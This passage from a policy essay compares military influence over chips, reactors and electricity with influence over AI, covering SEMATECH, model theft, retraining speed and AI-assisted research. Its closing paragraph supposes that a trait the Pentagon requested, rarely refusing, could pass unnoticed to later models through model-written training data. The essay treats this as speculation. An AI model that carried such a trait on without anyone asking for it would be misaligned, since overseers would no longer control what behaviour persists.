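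Pham's essay in the Hamiltonian Journal has the same weakness. He wants a national AGI consortium modelled partly on SEMATECH, which was founded in the 1980s as a partnership between 14 chip companies and the Pentagon. The companies chose the research and paid half of the $200 million annual budget, and the Pentagon paid the rest. Pham credits SEMATECH with restoring American leadership in chips, but he does not mention the Pentagon's own failed programme to develop high-speed chips in the same decade.

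The cases are not independent either. American computers, chips and the internet drew on the same Cold War budgets and many of the same people, so they provide less evidence than three separate trials would. Ding and Dafoe would not count aircraft or nuclear power as general-purpose technologies, because their uses are too narrow.

This bias exaggerates how reliably military money produces such technologies. It matters less for judging whether a patron shaped one feature of a successful technology. The armed forces' demand for heat-resistant transistors is good evidence that they influenced the use of silicon, however many other projects failed.

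### What is different about AI

The U.S. government bought all the chips sold in 1962, but companies were already spending heavily on large language models when the Pentagon became a customer. The military therefore has less influence over AI than it had over chips, especially over basic designs such as the transformer.

Software is also almost free to copy. Early military orders helped chip makers learn to produce chips at lower cost, but an AI developer learns very little from supplying another copy of a finished model. The developer can give the Pentagon its own version without changing the one everyone else uses. Both differences weaken the Pentagon's influence on civilian products.

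The risk of theft, by contrast, strengthens military influence through secrecy, and it is the best part of Aschenbrenner's argument. A spy who steals the plans of a reactor still has to build it, while one who steals a model's files needs only enough chips to run it. Security agencies therefore have a strong reason to control who works at a laboratory and what it publishes.

A developer can retrain a model's behaviour in weeks, while replacing a country's reactors takes decades. The Pentagon can therefore ask for changes to a finished product, which strengthens its influence in the short run. But the developer can reverse those changes just as quickly if other customers object, which weakens the Pentagon's influence in the long run. AI has less of the lock-in that kept American power companies using light-water reactors.

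Finally, AI differs from electricity because it now helps to build its successors. Ding and Dafoe attribute electricity's long delay to the inventions, skills and reorganisation it required. AI may be able to do some of that work itself and so reach armies sooner. But that help may not overcome resistance within the military, such as Navy captains' opposition to radio.

This ability weakens the Pentagon's position as a customer, because a company can use its newest model to develop the next one before the Pentagon has either. But it also gives the government more reason to compel companies by law. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. The following decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, before the last of the Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed. A government that believed this would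 be less willing to bargain with a supplier over terms.

Developers could also bring back a form of lock-in when they use one model to write or grade the training material for the next. A habit the Pentagon asked for, such as rarely refusing, might pass to later models without anyone asking for it again. That would strengthen military influence, but nobody has shown it happening with a military requirement.
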